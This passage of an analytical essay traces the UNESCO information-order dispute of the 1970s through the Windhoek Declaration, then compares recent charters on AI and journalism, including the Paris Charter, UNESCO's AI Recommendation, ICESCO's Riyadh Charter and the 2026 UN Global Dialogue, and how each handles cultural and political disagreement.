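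A dispute over satellites had already shown the difficulty. According to McPhail (1981), in *Electronic Colonialism*, the new states' two big worries were the news agencies and direct satellite broadcasting. In 1972 UNESCO called for broadcasters to get a receiving country's consent before beaming programmes into its homes. The United States called this censorship and lost a test vote by 100 to 1. A consent rule protects a small country from a broadcaster it cannot answer, but it also lets that country's government decide what its citizens may watch.

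### How negotiators changed the 1978 Declaration

The Soviet Union had meanwhile proposed a UNESCO declaration on the mass media. The draft presented at UNESCO's 1976 conference in Nairobi included an article making states responsible for the international activities of all media under their jurisdiction. This would give states both a reason and an excuse to control the media. Western governments objected to the article and to the draft's reference to a United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism.

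UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, avoided a vote by postponing the draft and promising a commission to study the world's communication problems. A British journalist, a Peruvian journalist and diplomat, and the Finnish media scholar Kaarle Nordenstreng then worked on a compromise in private. Nordenstreng explains in *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO* (2010) that he represented the socialist East, although Moscow had given him no mandate. He was also president of the Prague-based International Organization of Journalists, which generally sided with the Soviet bloc. His histories of the dispute are the most detailed, but he wrote them as a participant.

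Western diplomats offered developing countries training and satellite services, partly to draw attention away from the declaration. The declaration passed by consensus in Paris in November 1978, after three more weeks of bargaining. Dalley told Congress that the text no longer mentioned government control. The title had also changed, from principles "governing the use" of the mass media to principles concerning their "contribution" to peace and human rights. The central phrase of UNESCO's *Declaration on Fundamental Principles concerning the Contribution of the Mass Media* (1978) combines the Western demand for a "free flow" of information with the developing countries' demand for a "wider and better balanced dissemination" of it.

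The final text still left governments some room to justify censorship. Article 11 calls for favourable conditions for the media, in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but "with due respect for the legislative and administrative provisions" of member states. If an editor cited the human rights clause against a censor, the censor could reply with the clause about national law.

### The MacBride Commission

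The commission that M'Bow had promised began work in December 1977. Seán MacBride, an Irish statesman and Nobel peace laureate, chaired it, and the other fifteen members included Masmoudi, Somavia, the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez and the American journalism professor Elie Abel. The MacBride Commission's report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), criticised corporate control of the media, one-way flows of information, censorship and government controls.

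In its 82 recommendations, the commission asked developing countries to build up their own news agencies and broadcasting, and rich countries to help them. It wanted legal limits on media concentration, and it wanted governments to abolish censorship and admit foreign correspondents. It declined to propose licences for journalists. These proposals were far from a programme of state control, even if some of the commission's sponsors had hoped for one.

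Supporters of the new order criticised the report too. García Márquez and Somavia warned in a comment printed in the report that money and training alone would not solve the problem, and that a large Western aid plan would tend to spread Western values and serve multinational companies. The Dutch scholar Hamelink recalls in *The MacBride Report today* that he and other early critics thought the commission had failed to analyse corporate power seriously, and that they expected the new information order to belong to the multinationals.

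When UNESCO's members met in Belgrade in 1980 to discuss the report, they agreed on a list of eleven things on which the new order "could be based". It included press freedom, the removal of obstacles to a free flow of news, an end to the harmful effects of monopolies "public or private", and respect for each people's cultural identity. The list did not rank these or include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Afterwards an American official said that UNESCO was turning away from "Soviet-inspired ideological approaches", while a Soviet official called the same outcome "a major victory for the socialist and developing countries". The two sides had accepted the same words but disagreed about which principles the words expressed, so this was not an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense.

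### Talloires and the withdrawals

In May 1981, 63 delegates from 21 countries met in the French village of Talloires to respond to UNESCO. Most were owners, managers or leading journalists of private media. Most came from the West, but a few came from countries such as Egypt, Jamaica and Malaysia. The Christian Science Monitor's *West's media admonish UNESCO* reports that they called for an end to censorship and rejected any international code of journalistic ethics. They also rejected the licensing of journalists and any special status meant to protect them. Such a status would require a body to decide who counts as a journalist, and that body could also revoke a journalist's press card.

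Nordenstreng objects to the Talloires Declaration's claim that press freedom is a basic human right. He points out that international law gives freedom of expression to individuals, not to newspaper companies. He is right that an owner's freedom can differ from a reader's, but a government that closes a newspaper also silences its writers.

Western publishers opposed international codes written by governments, but not every international code. The distinction matters because a government, unlike a publishers' federation, can jail people who break its rules. The publishers' international federation, FIEJ, produced the *Federation International des Editeurs de Journaux Code of Newspaper Practice* (1981) as a direct response to UNESCO. It also offered the code as a model to newspapers in poorer countries, then called the Third World. An editor in Senegal might still have questioned the federation's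 right to write a model for that country's newspapers.

The US House of Representatives then backed a threat to withhold the US contribution, about a quarter of UNESCO's budget, if UNESCO licensed journalists, censored news or imposed a compulsory code. Nordenstreng says there was no evidence that UNESCO had restricted the flow of news. The United States gave notice anyway and left at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later. Time's *Angry at its leftist tilt, the U.S. pulls out* quotes the official reasons, which included hostility to a free press and "unrestrained budgetary expansion". According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the State Department also thought UNESCO was badly managed and biased against Israel.

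The press dispute was one grievance among several. Nordenstreng believes the United States left UNESCO mainly because it disliked being outvoted. Some opponents of the new order disagreed with leaving. Kroeger reports in *UNESCO pullout intent is reform* that Leonard Sussman, a longtime critic of UNESCO's press proposals, wanted the United States to stay and fight for reform. Western negotiators had already removed the worst passages of the 1978 draft by working within UNESCO.

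### The journalists' principles of 1983

Journalists' organisations wrote their own text during the same years, at meetings under UNESCO's auspices. They completed the *International Principles of Professional Ethics in Journalism* in Paris in November 1983 and said they represented 400,000 working journalists. The International Federation of Journalists, to which most Western unions belonged, had taken part earlier but did not attend the final meeting.

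Several of the ten principles would fit easily into a Western code. Journalists should report facts in context, refuse bribes and protect their sources, and they may refuse to work against their convictions. Other principles are about nations. Principle VII requires "due respect for the national community, its democratic institutions and public morals". Principle VIII endorses democracy and human rights as universal values, and also each people's right to choose its own political and cultural system. Principle X gives journalists a special duty to promote the new information order by "fostering peaceful and friendly relations among States and peoples".

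None of the ten principles mentions censorship. If a reporter discovered that her government was arming rebels in a neighbouring country, Principle II would require her to report the facts, but her government could say that publishing them breached Principle X. The right of each people to choose its system has a similar gap, because it protects a country from outsiders but leaves unclear who speaks for a people that has never had a free vote. The organisations left each member to promote the principles in its own way, so nobody could use the document itself to punish the reporter.

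### A claim to be heard, or a cover for control

The best evidence that the complaint was justified comes from American negotiators who opposed it. John Reinhardt, who led their delegation in 1978, told Congress that people broadly conceded the disparities, and said of the developing countries, "They hear us very clearly, but we do not hear them clearly." The United Nations had noted the lack of news media in poorer countries as early as 1952, and in 1962 it expressed concern that 70% of the world's people lacked adequate access to information, so the complaint was not a Soviet invention.

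The British journalist Rosemary Righter argued in 1980 that the new order would give governments a larger role in the news and mobilise the media for national unity and political goals. *The U.S. and UNESCO at a Crossroads*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues more generally that the new "rights of peoples" would add to state power. Human rights traditionally limit the state, but governments would be the custodians of these new rights. The weak point of such rights, as in the dispute over "Asian values", is the question of who may speak for a people.

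Nordenstreng replies that the new order was meant to widen freedom of information and that no Third World dictator used it as an excuse to suppress the media. It is hard to believe that none did, and he offers no survey of cases to support the claim. Journalists' organisations met in Baghdad, under Saddam Hussein's rule, in early 1982 to insist that the new order did not mean censorship or licensing.

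Each reading seems right about some of the people in the movement. Nordenstreng himself calls it "a capricious gallery of forces rather than a solid coalition", and it included exiles from dictatorships as well as ministers of one-party states. The complaint about the agencies was sound, but it did not justify giving governments control of the remedy. UNESCO's voting rules made government control likely, because only states could vote, including those that imprisoned journalists.

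### African journalists at Windhoek

UNESCO took up the subject again as the Cold War was ending, this time consulting journalists. From 29 April to 3 May 1991 it held a seminar in Windhoek, the capital of newly independent Namibia, on the African press. The Nigerian press-freedom advocate Edetaen Ojo recalls that journalists came from all over Africa and that the international federations of publishers and journalists helped to organise the meeting.

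*The Windhoek Declaration* (1991) called an independent, pluralistic and free press essential to democracy and economic development. It reported that at least 17 journalists, editors or publishers were in African prisons and that 48 African journalists had been killed because of their work since 1969. It also listed less visible controls, such as licensing and restrictions on newsprint and visas. It asked African states to guarantee press freedom in their constitutions and to release jailed journalists. UNESCO's General Conference endorsed the declaration the same year, and in 1993 the United Nations made 3 May World Press Freedom Day.

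After the Windhoek seminar, a government could no longer credibly say that only foreigners wanted a free press in Africa. Western-backed organisations helped to run the seminar, its participants worked in the press and so had an interest in the result, and a few days of meetings could not show what most Africans believed. But African journalists had been going to prison for their work long before the seminar, and the people censorship hurts most have a better claim to be heard on it than the officials who impose it.

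The declaration also kept much of the older complaint. The participants defined an independent press as free from "governmental, political or economic control" and from control of the materials and infrastructure that publishing needs, and they said a pluralistic press meant an end to "monopolies of any kind". They disagreed with the earlier movement mainly about who should receive help. They wanted donors to fund non-governmental newspapers directly, and to fund public media only where the authorities guaranteed their independence. They also wanted each country to have a code of ethics that its government had not written.

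The declaration did not achieve these aims. Angula (2020), a Namibian commentator, complains that 29 years after it was made in Namibia, white Namibians still owned 90% of the country's private media. If that figure is even roughly right, Namibia's press became freer of the state, but its ownership did not become very plural.

### Parallels with AI governance

In 2021 UNESCO returned to setting global principles for a new technology with its Recommendation on the ethics of AI, and several writers have compared the old dispute with the present one. In the fullest comparison, *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI*, Schoemaker (2026) likens the few news agencies of the 1970s to the few American and Chinese companies that now hold most of the cloud computing, training data and large AI models. He also finds that, as in the earlier dispute, both people who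 want economic development and people who want tighter state security appeal to "sovereignty". He concludes that the new information order's "concerns were right" but its "governance model was not".

Schoemaker thinks the demand failed partly because it depended on a single forum of governments, which powerful states could lobby, discredit and then abandon. He recommends spreading AI governance across many bodies that also include companies, experts and citizens' groups. He also recommends a separate track for citizens at the UN's dialogue on AI and at the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. The Windhoek Declaration gives his view some support, since the text changed a great deal once journalists wrote it. Nordenstreng is more pessimistic and concludes that power, not argument, decides such disputes. If he is right, a better forum would not have kept the United States in UNESCO and would not bind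 an AI company that chose not to take part.

Hamelink prefers local initiatives to commissions of experts. He doubts that commissions can help at all, because their search for consensus hides political disagreement. The Belgrade list supports this diagnosis, and it is a reason to ask the signatories of any AI charter how they would apply it to a hard case before trusting that they agree. Neither the state-responsibility article nor the proposed tribunal ever took effect, so we cannot tell from this history whether a global code would affect the news as the Talloires delegates feared or as the New Delhi ministers hoped.

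## How global charters handle disagreement

In July 2023 Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom group based in Paris, began work on the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which it published on 10 November. Journalists, campaigners and AI researchers wrote the charter, whereas governments had negotiated UNESCO's 1978 declaration.

### The Paris Charter

The commission that wrote the Paris Charter had 32 members from 20 countries, according to the Thomson Foundation's *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism unveiled*. Its chair was Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. WAN-IFRA (2023), the world association of news publishers, counted 21 members from 13 countries at the commission's launch, so at least eleven people joined after the work had begun. Drafting took only three months, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *The Paris Charter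 on AI and Journalism* (2023).

RSF published the charter with sixteen partner organisations. WAN-IFRA's launch announcement named the first ten, nine of which had head offices in Europe or North America, including the Committee to Protect Journalists in New York and the International Press Institute in Vienna. The exception was the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union in Kuala Lumpur. CIPESA, a digital-policy group in Kampala, and the European Federation of Journalists in Brussels joined later. Some of the Western partners do much of their work with journalists in poorer countries, so the location of a head office is only rough evidence of whose views a partner brought.

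The drafters' reading list was also mostly Western. RSF's *AI and Media Ethics*, a background paper for the project, traces journalism ethics to the start of modern journalism in Europe. The three codes it names are the Munich Charter of 1971, a European parliamentary resolution and the global charter of the International Federation of Journalists. It leaves out the International Principles of 1983, which include duties towards the national community. It does warn, under a heading about "little common ground", that published AI guidelines use the same words, such as "transparency" and "fairness", but differ on what they mean and how to apply them.

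Most of the ten principles apply existing newsroom duties to AI. Under these principles, journalism ethics should guide the choice of technology, people should make the editorial decisions, and outlets should be accountable for whatever they publish. Outlets should also tell readers when they use AI, track where material came from, and distinguish authentic images from synthetic ones. Independent evaluators should check an AI system before journalists use it. Personalised feeds should keep the news diverse and accurate. Journalists should take part in governing AI, and AI companies should pay for the journalism they use.

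The drafters based all this on a right to information drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. Their preamble calls the social role of journalism a cornerstone of democracy. Principle 9 asks journalists to make sure that AI governance respects "democratic values" and that the development of AI reflects the diversity of people and cultures, but it does not rank the two.

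Cultural diversity and democracy often don't conflict. A developer who adds more Urdu newspapers to a model's training text serves cultural diversity without harming democracy. But suppose the Thai government wants chatbots to stop summarising criticism of the king, because reverence for the monarchy is part of Thai culture. The commitment to cultural diversity in principle 9 seems to support the request, but the commitment to democracy counts against it. Given the preamble, most signatories would probably side with democracy. A royalist in Bangkok could fairly reply that the signatories also made a commitment to Thai culture and set no limit on it.

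### Why publishers refused to sign

WAN-IFRA helped draft the charter but declined to endorse the final version. It objected only to principle 3, under which an independent evaluation "must robustly demonstrate adherence to the core values of journalistic ethics" before journalists use a system. WAN-IFRA's chief executive, Vincent Peyrègne, argued in its statement that publishers are legally responsible for what they publish and choose their tools partly on commercial grounds. He said they should therefore write their own safeguards and not leave the choice to "an undetermined external body". Martha Ramos, who represented WAN-IFRA in the drafting, thought AI was changing too fast for evaluation in advance, and that outside checks could interfere with companies' internal policies.

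These concerns are about companies' freedom to run their own businesses. WAN-IFRA did not object to the charter's account of democracy or complain that it neglected any religion or region, and Peyrègne said the ten points were generally welcome as a first framework. The association continued to back the Global Principles for Artificial Intelligence, which publishers had agreed among themselves. WAN-IFRA's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) describes a later campaign, also supported by the association, that makes demands of AI companies.

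Peyrègne is right that the drafters left the evaluating body "undetermined", and this gap matters for cultural disputes too. An evaluator in Paris and one in Karachi could test the same translation model for harm and disagree about whether it should pass if it repeats a blasphemous sentence in full.

There is little evidence that newsrooms have adopted the Paris Charter. RSF's head at the time, Christophe Deloire, called it "the first international ethical benchmark for AI and journalism" in the announcement by OCCRP (2023), an investigative reporting network and one of the partners. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, welcomed the charter and offered its own standards as an easy way to put it into practice. But support from organisations that serve journalists doesn't show how many editors changed their rules. Two years later, most of the American outlets that Russell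 and colleagues checked still had no public AI policy.

### How states negotiated UNESCO's text

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, covers AI in every field from medicine to courts and has only a few paragraphs on news. It says states should ensure that people find diverse viewpoints online, that users learn why a platform removed something and can appeal, and that recommendation systems make local content easier to find. It also encourages states to examine how automated translation affects "the nuances of human language and expression", which in the Lahore case would include the choice between *tauheen-e-risalat* and "blasphemy".

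Twenty-four independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions wrote the first draft. Governments then revised it, and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records their arguments. Forty-eight states had sent written comments, and 102 attended the formal meetings in April and June 2021. Between those meetings, experts from 70 countries spent twelve days on more than 300 amendments. According to UNESCO, 193 states adopted the final text by acclamation. About a quarter of them had commented in writing and just over half had attended the formal meetings, so many governments consented by not objecting to a text that others had written.

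Paragraph 65, the clause most relevant to cultural disagreement, tells states to keep AI consistent with human rights law while fully considering "local customs and religious traditions", but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Human rights therefore prevail in a conflict, whereas principle 9 of the Paris Charter does not say which side prevails. Iran and Russia both tried to delete the reference to the precedence of human rights. Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and religious traditions, so the dispute was not simply between secular and religious governments. The other delegates regarded the sentence as a delicate compromise and kept it whole.

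But a ranking helps only those who can point to a right, and the same delegates had reduced the number of rights people could point to. Some states did not want the Recommendation to call anything a right unless it was called one in the Universal Declaration. The negotiators therefore agreed to stop describing access to information as a right, and they replaced a mention of barriers to "rights to information" with barriers to access. Two years later, RSF's drafters based their charter on that right. Under the Recommendation, states should still respect freedom of expression and access to information, and the Universal Declaration protects the freedom to receive information. But a censor can argue that governments considered the stronger wording and rejected it.

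Delegates protected other strong passages by stressing that states did not have to follow them. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, arguing that the text was non-binding and each country's laws would apply anyway. At Russia's request, the meeting added that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Other delegates then cited those words as a reason not to soften the passage about companies. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that journalists at the launch raised the fact that the agreement was not binding, and that officials called it a step in the right direction.

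The Recommendation remains UNESCO's standard on AI, and dozens of governments have used the assessment it provides for to measure how ready they are to apply it. The United States, where most of the leading chatbots come from, was not a member in 2021, so it observed the negotiations but had no vote on the text. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026, which will leave it without a vote on the Recommendation's revision.

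### Methods for living with disagreement

The simplest way for drafters to agree on a text without agreeing on its hardest cases is to use general words. Principle 8 of the Paris Charter, for instance, says that personalised news should uphold "diversity and the integrity of information". This is enough to condemn a feed that carries only the ruling party's statements, but it doesn't help an editor with an unproven claim of fraud on election night in Kenya, because diversity is a reason to include the claim and integrity may be a reason to wait. UNESCO's 1980 Belgrade list had the same weakness.

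General wording can also include a tradition that a more explicit text might have excluded. UNESCO's Recommendation describes human beings as parts of a greater whole, joined by "an organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity". The British delegation asked where this came from, and the rapporteur's report identifies the source as ubuntu, a word the adopted text never uses. A Buddhist or a socialist can accept the paragraph for their own reasons, much as Rawls hoped people would. But African readers cannot easily hold anyone to what ubuntu means, because nothing in the paragraph points other readers to it.

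Another method is to rely on the authority of treaties that states have already signed. This works best in Europe, where the Council of Europe, a body of 46 states separate from the European Union, has a human rights convention and a court to enforce it. A committee of the Council's member states adopted the *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism* (2024) on 30 November 2023, three weeks after the Paris Charter came out. The guidelines' stated aim is to make journalists' use of AI "compatible with the Convention, in particular its articles 10, 8 and 14", which protect free expression, private life and equal treatment.

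Human rights treaties settle many questions. For example, no member state can defend a ban on all criticism of its government as a local custom. But treaties contain exceptions, and disputes about religion tend to fall inside them. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that protect morals or the rights of others. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights upheld an Austrian fine on a woman who had suggested at a seminar that the Prophet Muhammad was a paedophile, partly because it considered national authorities better placed to judge what would disturb religious peace in Austria. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, had said in 2011 that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with the Covenant, which has similar exceptions. Pakistan ratified the Covenant in 2010 and kept its blasphemy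 law, while China has signed it but never ratified it. An AI developer told to follow human rights law could therefore reach opposite answers about the same sentence, depending on which body the developer consulted.

Drafters still use this method because it lets them avoid renegotiating the foundations. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (2025) brings together the free-expression officials of the UN, the African and Inter-American human rights systems, and the OSCE, a security organisation of European, Central Asian and North American states. Much of Asia and the Arab world has no regional counterpart that could have joined them.

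Some clauses leave the decision to whoever applies the text. The Council of Europe's guidelines begin by stating that a news organisation's AI should "align with the values of the news organisation in question". This avoids a single European editorial line and lets a Catholic weekly and a secular tabloid set up the same tool differently. The next sentence adds human rights and the media's democratic role, so a state broadcaster could not simply declare obedience to be its core value. The clause does not address disagreement within the organisation, or between the organisation and its readers. UNESCO's equivalent clause leaves implementation to the "constitutional practice and governing structures of each State", which gives the choice to governments. This does not help people who disagree with the constitution itself, such as an Ahmadi in Pakistan.

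Delegation becomes harder when the product crosses a border, as most chatbots do. Paragraph 120 of the Recommendation says that developers from countries with ethical standards on AI should respect those standards when they export to countries without them, while also respecting the "domestic legislation, standards and practices of these countries". Suppose a French company has promised at home never to hide relevant facts from readers, and now sells its news assistant in Thailand. Under the first half of the paragraph, the assistant should summarise the BBC's profile of the king for users in Bangkok, but under the second half the company should respect the law under which Jatupat went to prison for sharing that profile. The company can do both only by withdrawing the product, or perhaps by telling users that it has left something out and why. AI exporters are accused both of lowering their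 standards abroad and of imposing them. The paragraph addresses both charges but gives no way to choose between them when an exporter can't avoid both.

Rules of procedure are more promising. The Council of Europe's guidelines accept that "many values are not absolute" and require trade-offs. At a minimum, they call for a "documented, organisation-wide process of identifying, negotiating and determining the core values". Under the guidelines, newsrooms should also explain this process to the public, let people raise concerns and take those concerns into account, and ask suppliers what values a model "has been optimised for". In the case of the Danish cartoons, a newsroom could choose either way whether to show them in an AI summary, but someone would have to make that choice deliberately, write it down and face complaints from readers who think it was wrong. If the test of imposition is whether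 people can challenge and change a rule, this method does better than the others. Its weakness is that a newsroom can hold the meetings and record the objections, yet still let the same few editors win each time. Small outlets may also lack the staff to do it, as the guidelines acknowledge.

Negotiating procedures can hide disagreement as well as reveal it. The chair of UNESCO's negotiations, a Kuwaiti diplomat, asked delegates to discuss only amendments that were important, substantive and submitted by the deadline. Without such limits the negotiators would probably have failed to finish, since they covered only a small part of the text in the first week. States that lost an argument could ask the rapporteur to record their objections. A separate document therefore records Russia's concern that some countries do not recognise the concept of "gender diversity", along with Russian and Iranian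 doubts about protection for whistle-blowers. Few users of the Recommendation will ever open that document, and someone who reads only the adopted text would think that all 193 states agreed with all of it.

The International Federation of Journalists (IFJ), the global body for journalists' unions, relies on bargaining. Its executive committee adopted *A call to action on ‘artificial intelligence’* (2024) in London in June 2024, and the federation repeated the recommendations in *World Press Freedom Day* (2025). The IFJ calls them "ideals intended as a starting point for negotiation" and regards agreements between unions and news companies as the quickest way to regulate AI in newsrooms. This approach is modest and practical, and it gives working journalists a say that charters rarely give them. But it depends on unions being free to bargain, which China, for one, does not allow, and it gives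 readers no part in the negotiations.

The IFJ handles clashes between cultures by the last method, silence. Its statement warns that AI tends to "reproduce the biases and myths that are most common in the input materials", especially about gender equality and minorities, and tells news organisations not to publish such biases. Most people would agree that a crude stereotype is a bias, but a conservative editor may regard a traditional view of marriage as a value her readers hold rather than a bias to remove. The statement does not address that disagreement. This silence lets unions from Oslo and Islamabad belong to the same federation, but it also leaves whoever configures the software to decide what counts as bias.

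None of the four texts mentions blasphemy or insulting a ruler, though people go to prison for both over things they publish or share. The omission is defensible, because a clause on blasphemy might have prevented consensus at UNESCO without giving a judge in Lahore any new guidance, and a charter that covers accuracy and disclosure well is better than none. The omission becomes misleading only when supporters present the text as a global agreement on values.

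### The UN Global Dialogue of July 2026

Governments have since moved the argument to a larger forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up after a 2024 agreement on digital policy. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The two co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia (United Nations, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 attendees and delegations from 163 countries, compared with the 102 member states at UNESCO's negotiation. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by complaining that an experiment was under way on the world's societies "without a plan, and without consent", as quoted in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

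Sharper criticism came from campaign groups from the Global South, a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and much of Asia that have a weaker position in the world economy. Two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, argued in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They said that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while poorer countries supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour "without the voice and power to shape" the outcome. They also argued that earlier summits had failed to deal with any of this.

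They asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the use of poorer countries' resources and labour for other people's profit
- a principle from climate law under which all states share a duty but richer ones carry more of it
- accountability for companies throughout the supply chains for data and AI
- rules on data that produce fairness between countries
- public investment in computing power that everyone can use

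These groups appealed to human rights rather than calling them a Western idea. They complained about ownership and exclusion, as critics of the news agencies had in the 1970s. A newsroom in Nairobi with access to public computing power could train a Swahili model on its own archive and depend less on a company in California. But a ministry could use the same machines to build a chatbot that never criticises the president. The coalitions want development "anchored" in rights and would presumably object, but their five demands include no safeguard for the press. Nobody elected the coalitions to speak for the South, or RSF's commission to speak for the world's readers.

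Part of the complaint reached the official record. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs' summary identified "four areas of emerging convergence". One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop and govern AI. Another was that AI has cultural and linguistic implications, but the summary did not propose a response to them. The co-chairs judged where views were converging, so "convergence" does not mean that 163 delegations agreed to a text. CADE's short list of recurring themes includes human rights, children and international cooperation, but not the power of companies.

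Civil society groups reacted more warmly than the coalitions' statement might suggest. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) called the meeting a rare opportunity at a time when chances for such cooperation are shrinking. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs for bringing in diverse groups, but also listed gaps and asked for a more inclusive second round, which is due in New York in 2027.

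## Charters that start from religious values

The co-chairs in Geneva noted that AI has cultural implications but did not propose a response. ICESCO, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, had been working on a response since 2022. Most of its 53 member states have Muslim majorities. It wants AI principles to start from the values of a particular civilisation rather than be written for everyone. Catholic leaders have also published AI principles, and a separate charter from Jeddah deals directly with news.

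### ICESCO and the Riyadh Charter

At a meeting in Rabat in December 2022, ICESCO's Executive Council approved an outline and told the organisation to write a charter for AI in education, science and culture. According to ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), experts held preparatory workshops in September 2023. Officials, academics and AI specialists from 23 states in Asia and the Middle East met in Muscat in July 2024, and a workshop for Africa and Latin America ended in Rabat on 30 August. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, launched the charter at a summit in Riyadh twelve days later, so the African participants probably had little chance to change the text. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), a government agency that had helped to finalise the charter, hosted the summit.

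The project therefore has two names, the Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter for ICESCO's draft and the Riyadh Charter for the text it launched with SDAIA. ICESCO treats them as one project but has described the contents in two ways. Its 2024 outline has separate principles for AI systems, people and institutions, and lists virtues that developers should have, such as wisdom. In December 2025 ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to put the charter into practice, and ICESCO (2025) then gave the charter's principles as fairness, privacy, reliability, transparency, accountability, humanity, and social and environmental benefits. These principles do not refer to Islam or the family, and they almost exactly match the seven headings of the AI ethics principles that SDAIA had published for Saudi Arabia in 2022.

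Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports that all 53 member states backed the charter at an Executive Council meeting in Tunisia. The vote did not change any country's laws, and the original mandate also called for approval by ICESCO's General Conference. The December 2025 agreement was still to "adopt and implement" the charter. Leaders MENA reports that an index launched in Baku is meant to turn the principles into measures of each country's readiness for AI.

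### Three complaints and a "local universal"

ICESCO makes three complaints about existing charters:

- Their principles are "presented as universal" but ignore differences between societies and cultures.
- They try to cover every sector, which leaves them general and abstract.
- They do not distinguish between AI that public institutions use and AI for commercial or private purposes.

The charge about universality is only partly fair to UNESCO. Its 2021 Recommendation tells states to consider local customs and religious traditions, but puts human rights first. ICESCO's members also belong to UNESCO, and they had accepted that text without a vote. The Saudi daily Okaz presents the Riyadh Charter as a product of the kingdom's early support for the Recommendation. ICESCO is right that many principles are abstract, but so are two of its own, "relevance" and "resilience". Its distinction between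 public and commercial AI would be useful for news, because a chatbot run by a state broadcaster carries a government's authority and readers may have no alternative to it.

ICESCO proposes a "local universal", meaning principles that fit the Islamic world's cultural, social and moral context but also "resonate with all of humanity". This could work like Rawls's overlapping consensus, with non-Muslims accepting the principles for their own reasons. The drafters say they want a dialogue with non-Muslim countries, so they probably have something like this in mind. But they also call Islam's moral guidance "both timeless and universal". If the principles are universal because Islam is, then ICESCO is making the same kind of claim that it criticises in others, and Christians could make the same claim for Christianity.

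Agreement from people outside the tradition means little unless they can also reject a principle. Many of these people live in ICESCO's member states. Muslims are a minority in Uganda and Gabon, for example.

ICESCO says it drew on UNESCO's Recommendation, the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the University of Montreal's 2018 Montreal Declaration. It also names the *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), by the human rights commission (OIC-IPHRC) of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 57 states. Most of the principles in ICESCO's 2024 outline have a clear precedent in the UNESCO, OECD and Montreal texts.

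| ICESCO's outline | Closest match in those three texts |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | UNESCO |
| Well-being, solidarity, prudence, responsibility | Montreal |
| Fairness, human control, accountability | UNESCO and the OECD |
| Truth and authenticity | Transparency and explainability in UNESCO and the OECD, but ICESCO asks for more |
| Keeping Islamic identity intact | UNESCO's respect for cultural diversity, applied to one culture |
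| The central role of the family | None |

ICESCO presents truth and authenticity as a new standard for AI. Under this principle, AI should add to human knowledge and protect honest scholarship, so a chatbot that invents a quotation is at fault even if a label says that a machine wrote it. Such a label could be enough to satisfy a transparency rule. The family principle is much harder to apply. If a pupil asks a school chatbot about her parents' divorce, the chatbot could follow the principle by urging a reconciliation or by helping her talk to both parents, and ICESCO's outline doesn't specify which.

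Unlike the earlier texts, ICESCO's 2024 account of its charter does not mention democracy. The OECD commits its members to democratic values, and the Montreal Declaration has a principle on democratic participation. ICESCO's members include absolute monarchies, so a clause on democracy might well have prevented agreement.

The ICESCO project covers education, science and culture, not news. But its drafters ask when it is ethical to use AI to "produce, transmit, and share knowledge", which is also a fair description of journalism.

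### The Jeddah Charter for Media Responsibility

In November 2023, seven weeks into the war in Gaza, the Muslim World League, a religious organisation based in Saudi Arabia, held a forum in Jeddah with the Union of OIC News Agencies (UNA) on the media's part in hatred and violence. Ajel News' *Jeddah to Host MWL-UNA Forum on Media Role in Inciting Violence* (2023) announced that the forum would particularly emphasise the Palestinian cause. The forum issued the Jeddah Charter for Media Responsibility, which the OIC's foreign ministers later welcomed.

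In the OIC's *Resolutions on Information Affairs* (2025), the ministers also summarised the forum's charge that biased coverage in some Western outlets makes it harder to expose Israeli violations and harder for Palestinians to obtain their rights. They give no examples or measurements, so the resolution documents the grievance without establishing that the coverage is biased. Developing countries made a similar complaint about Western news agencies in the 1970s.

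The charter itself, which appears in French as the Muslim World League's *La Charte de Djeddah sur la responsabilité des médias*, mentions neither Palestinians nor AI. It does warn against double standards and asks the media to support oppressed peoples. Its main duties for journalists are to:

- respect people's dignity and privacy, whatever their religion, nationality or ethnicity
- check facts, avoid invention and plagiarism, and gather information by honest means
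- treat hatred of Muslims, and other hatreds, as racism
- respect religious and national symbols
- avoid promoting vice, and oppose anything that disturbs the security of nations
- work in complete freedom, without pressure of any kind

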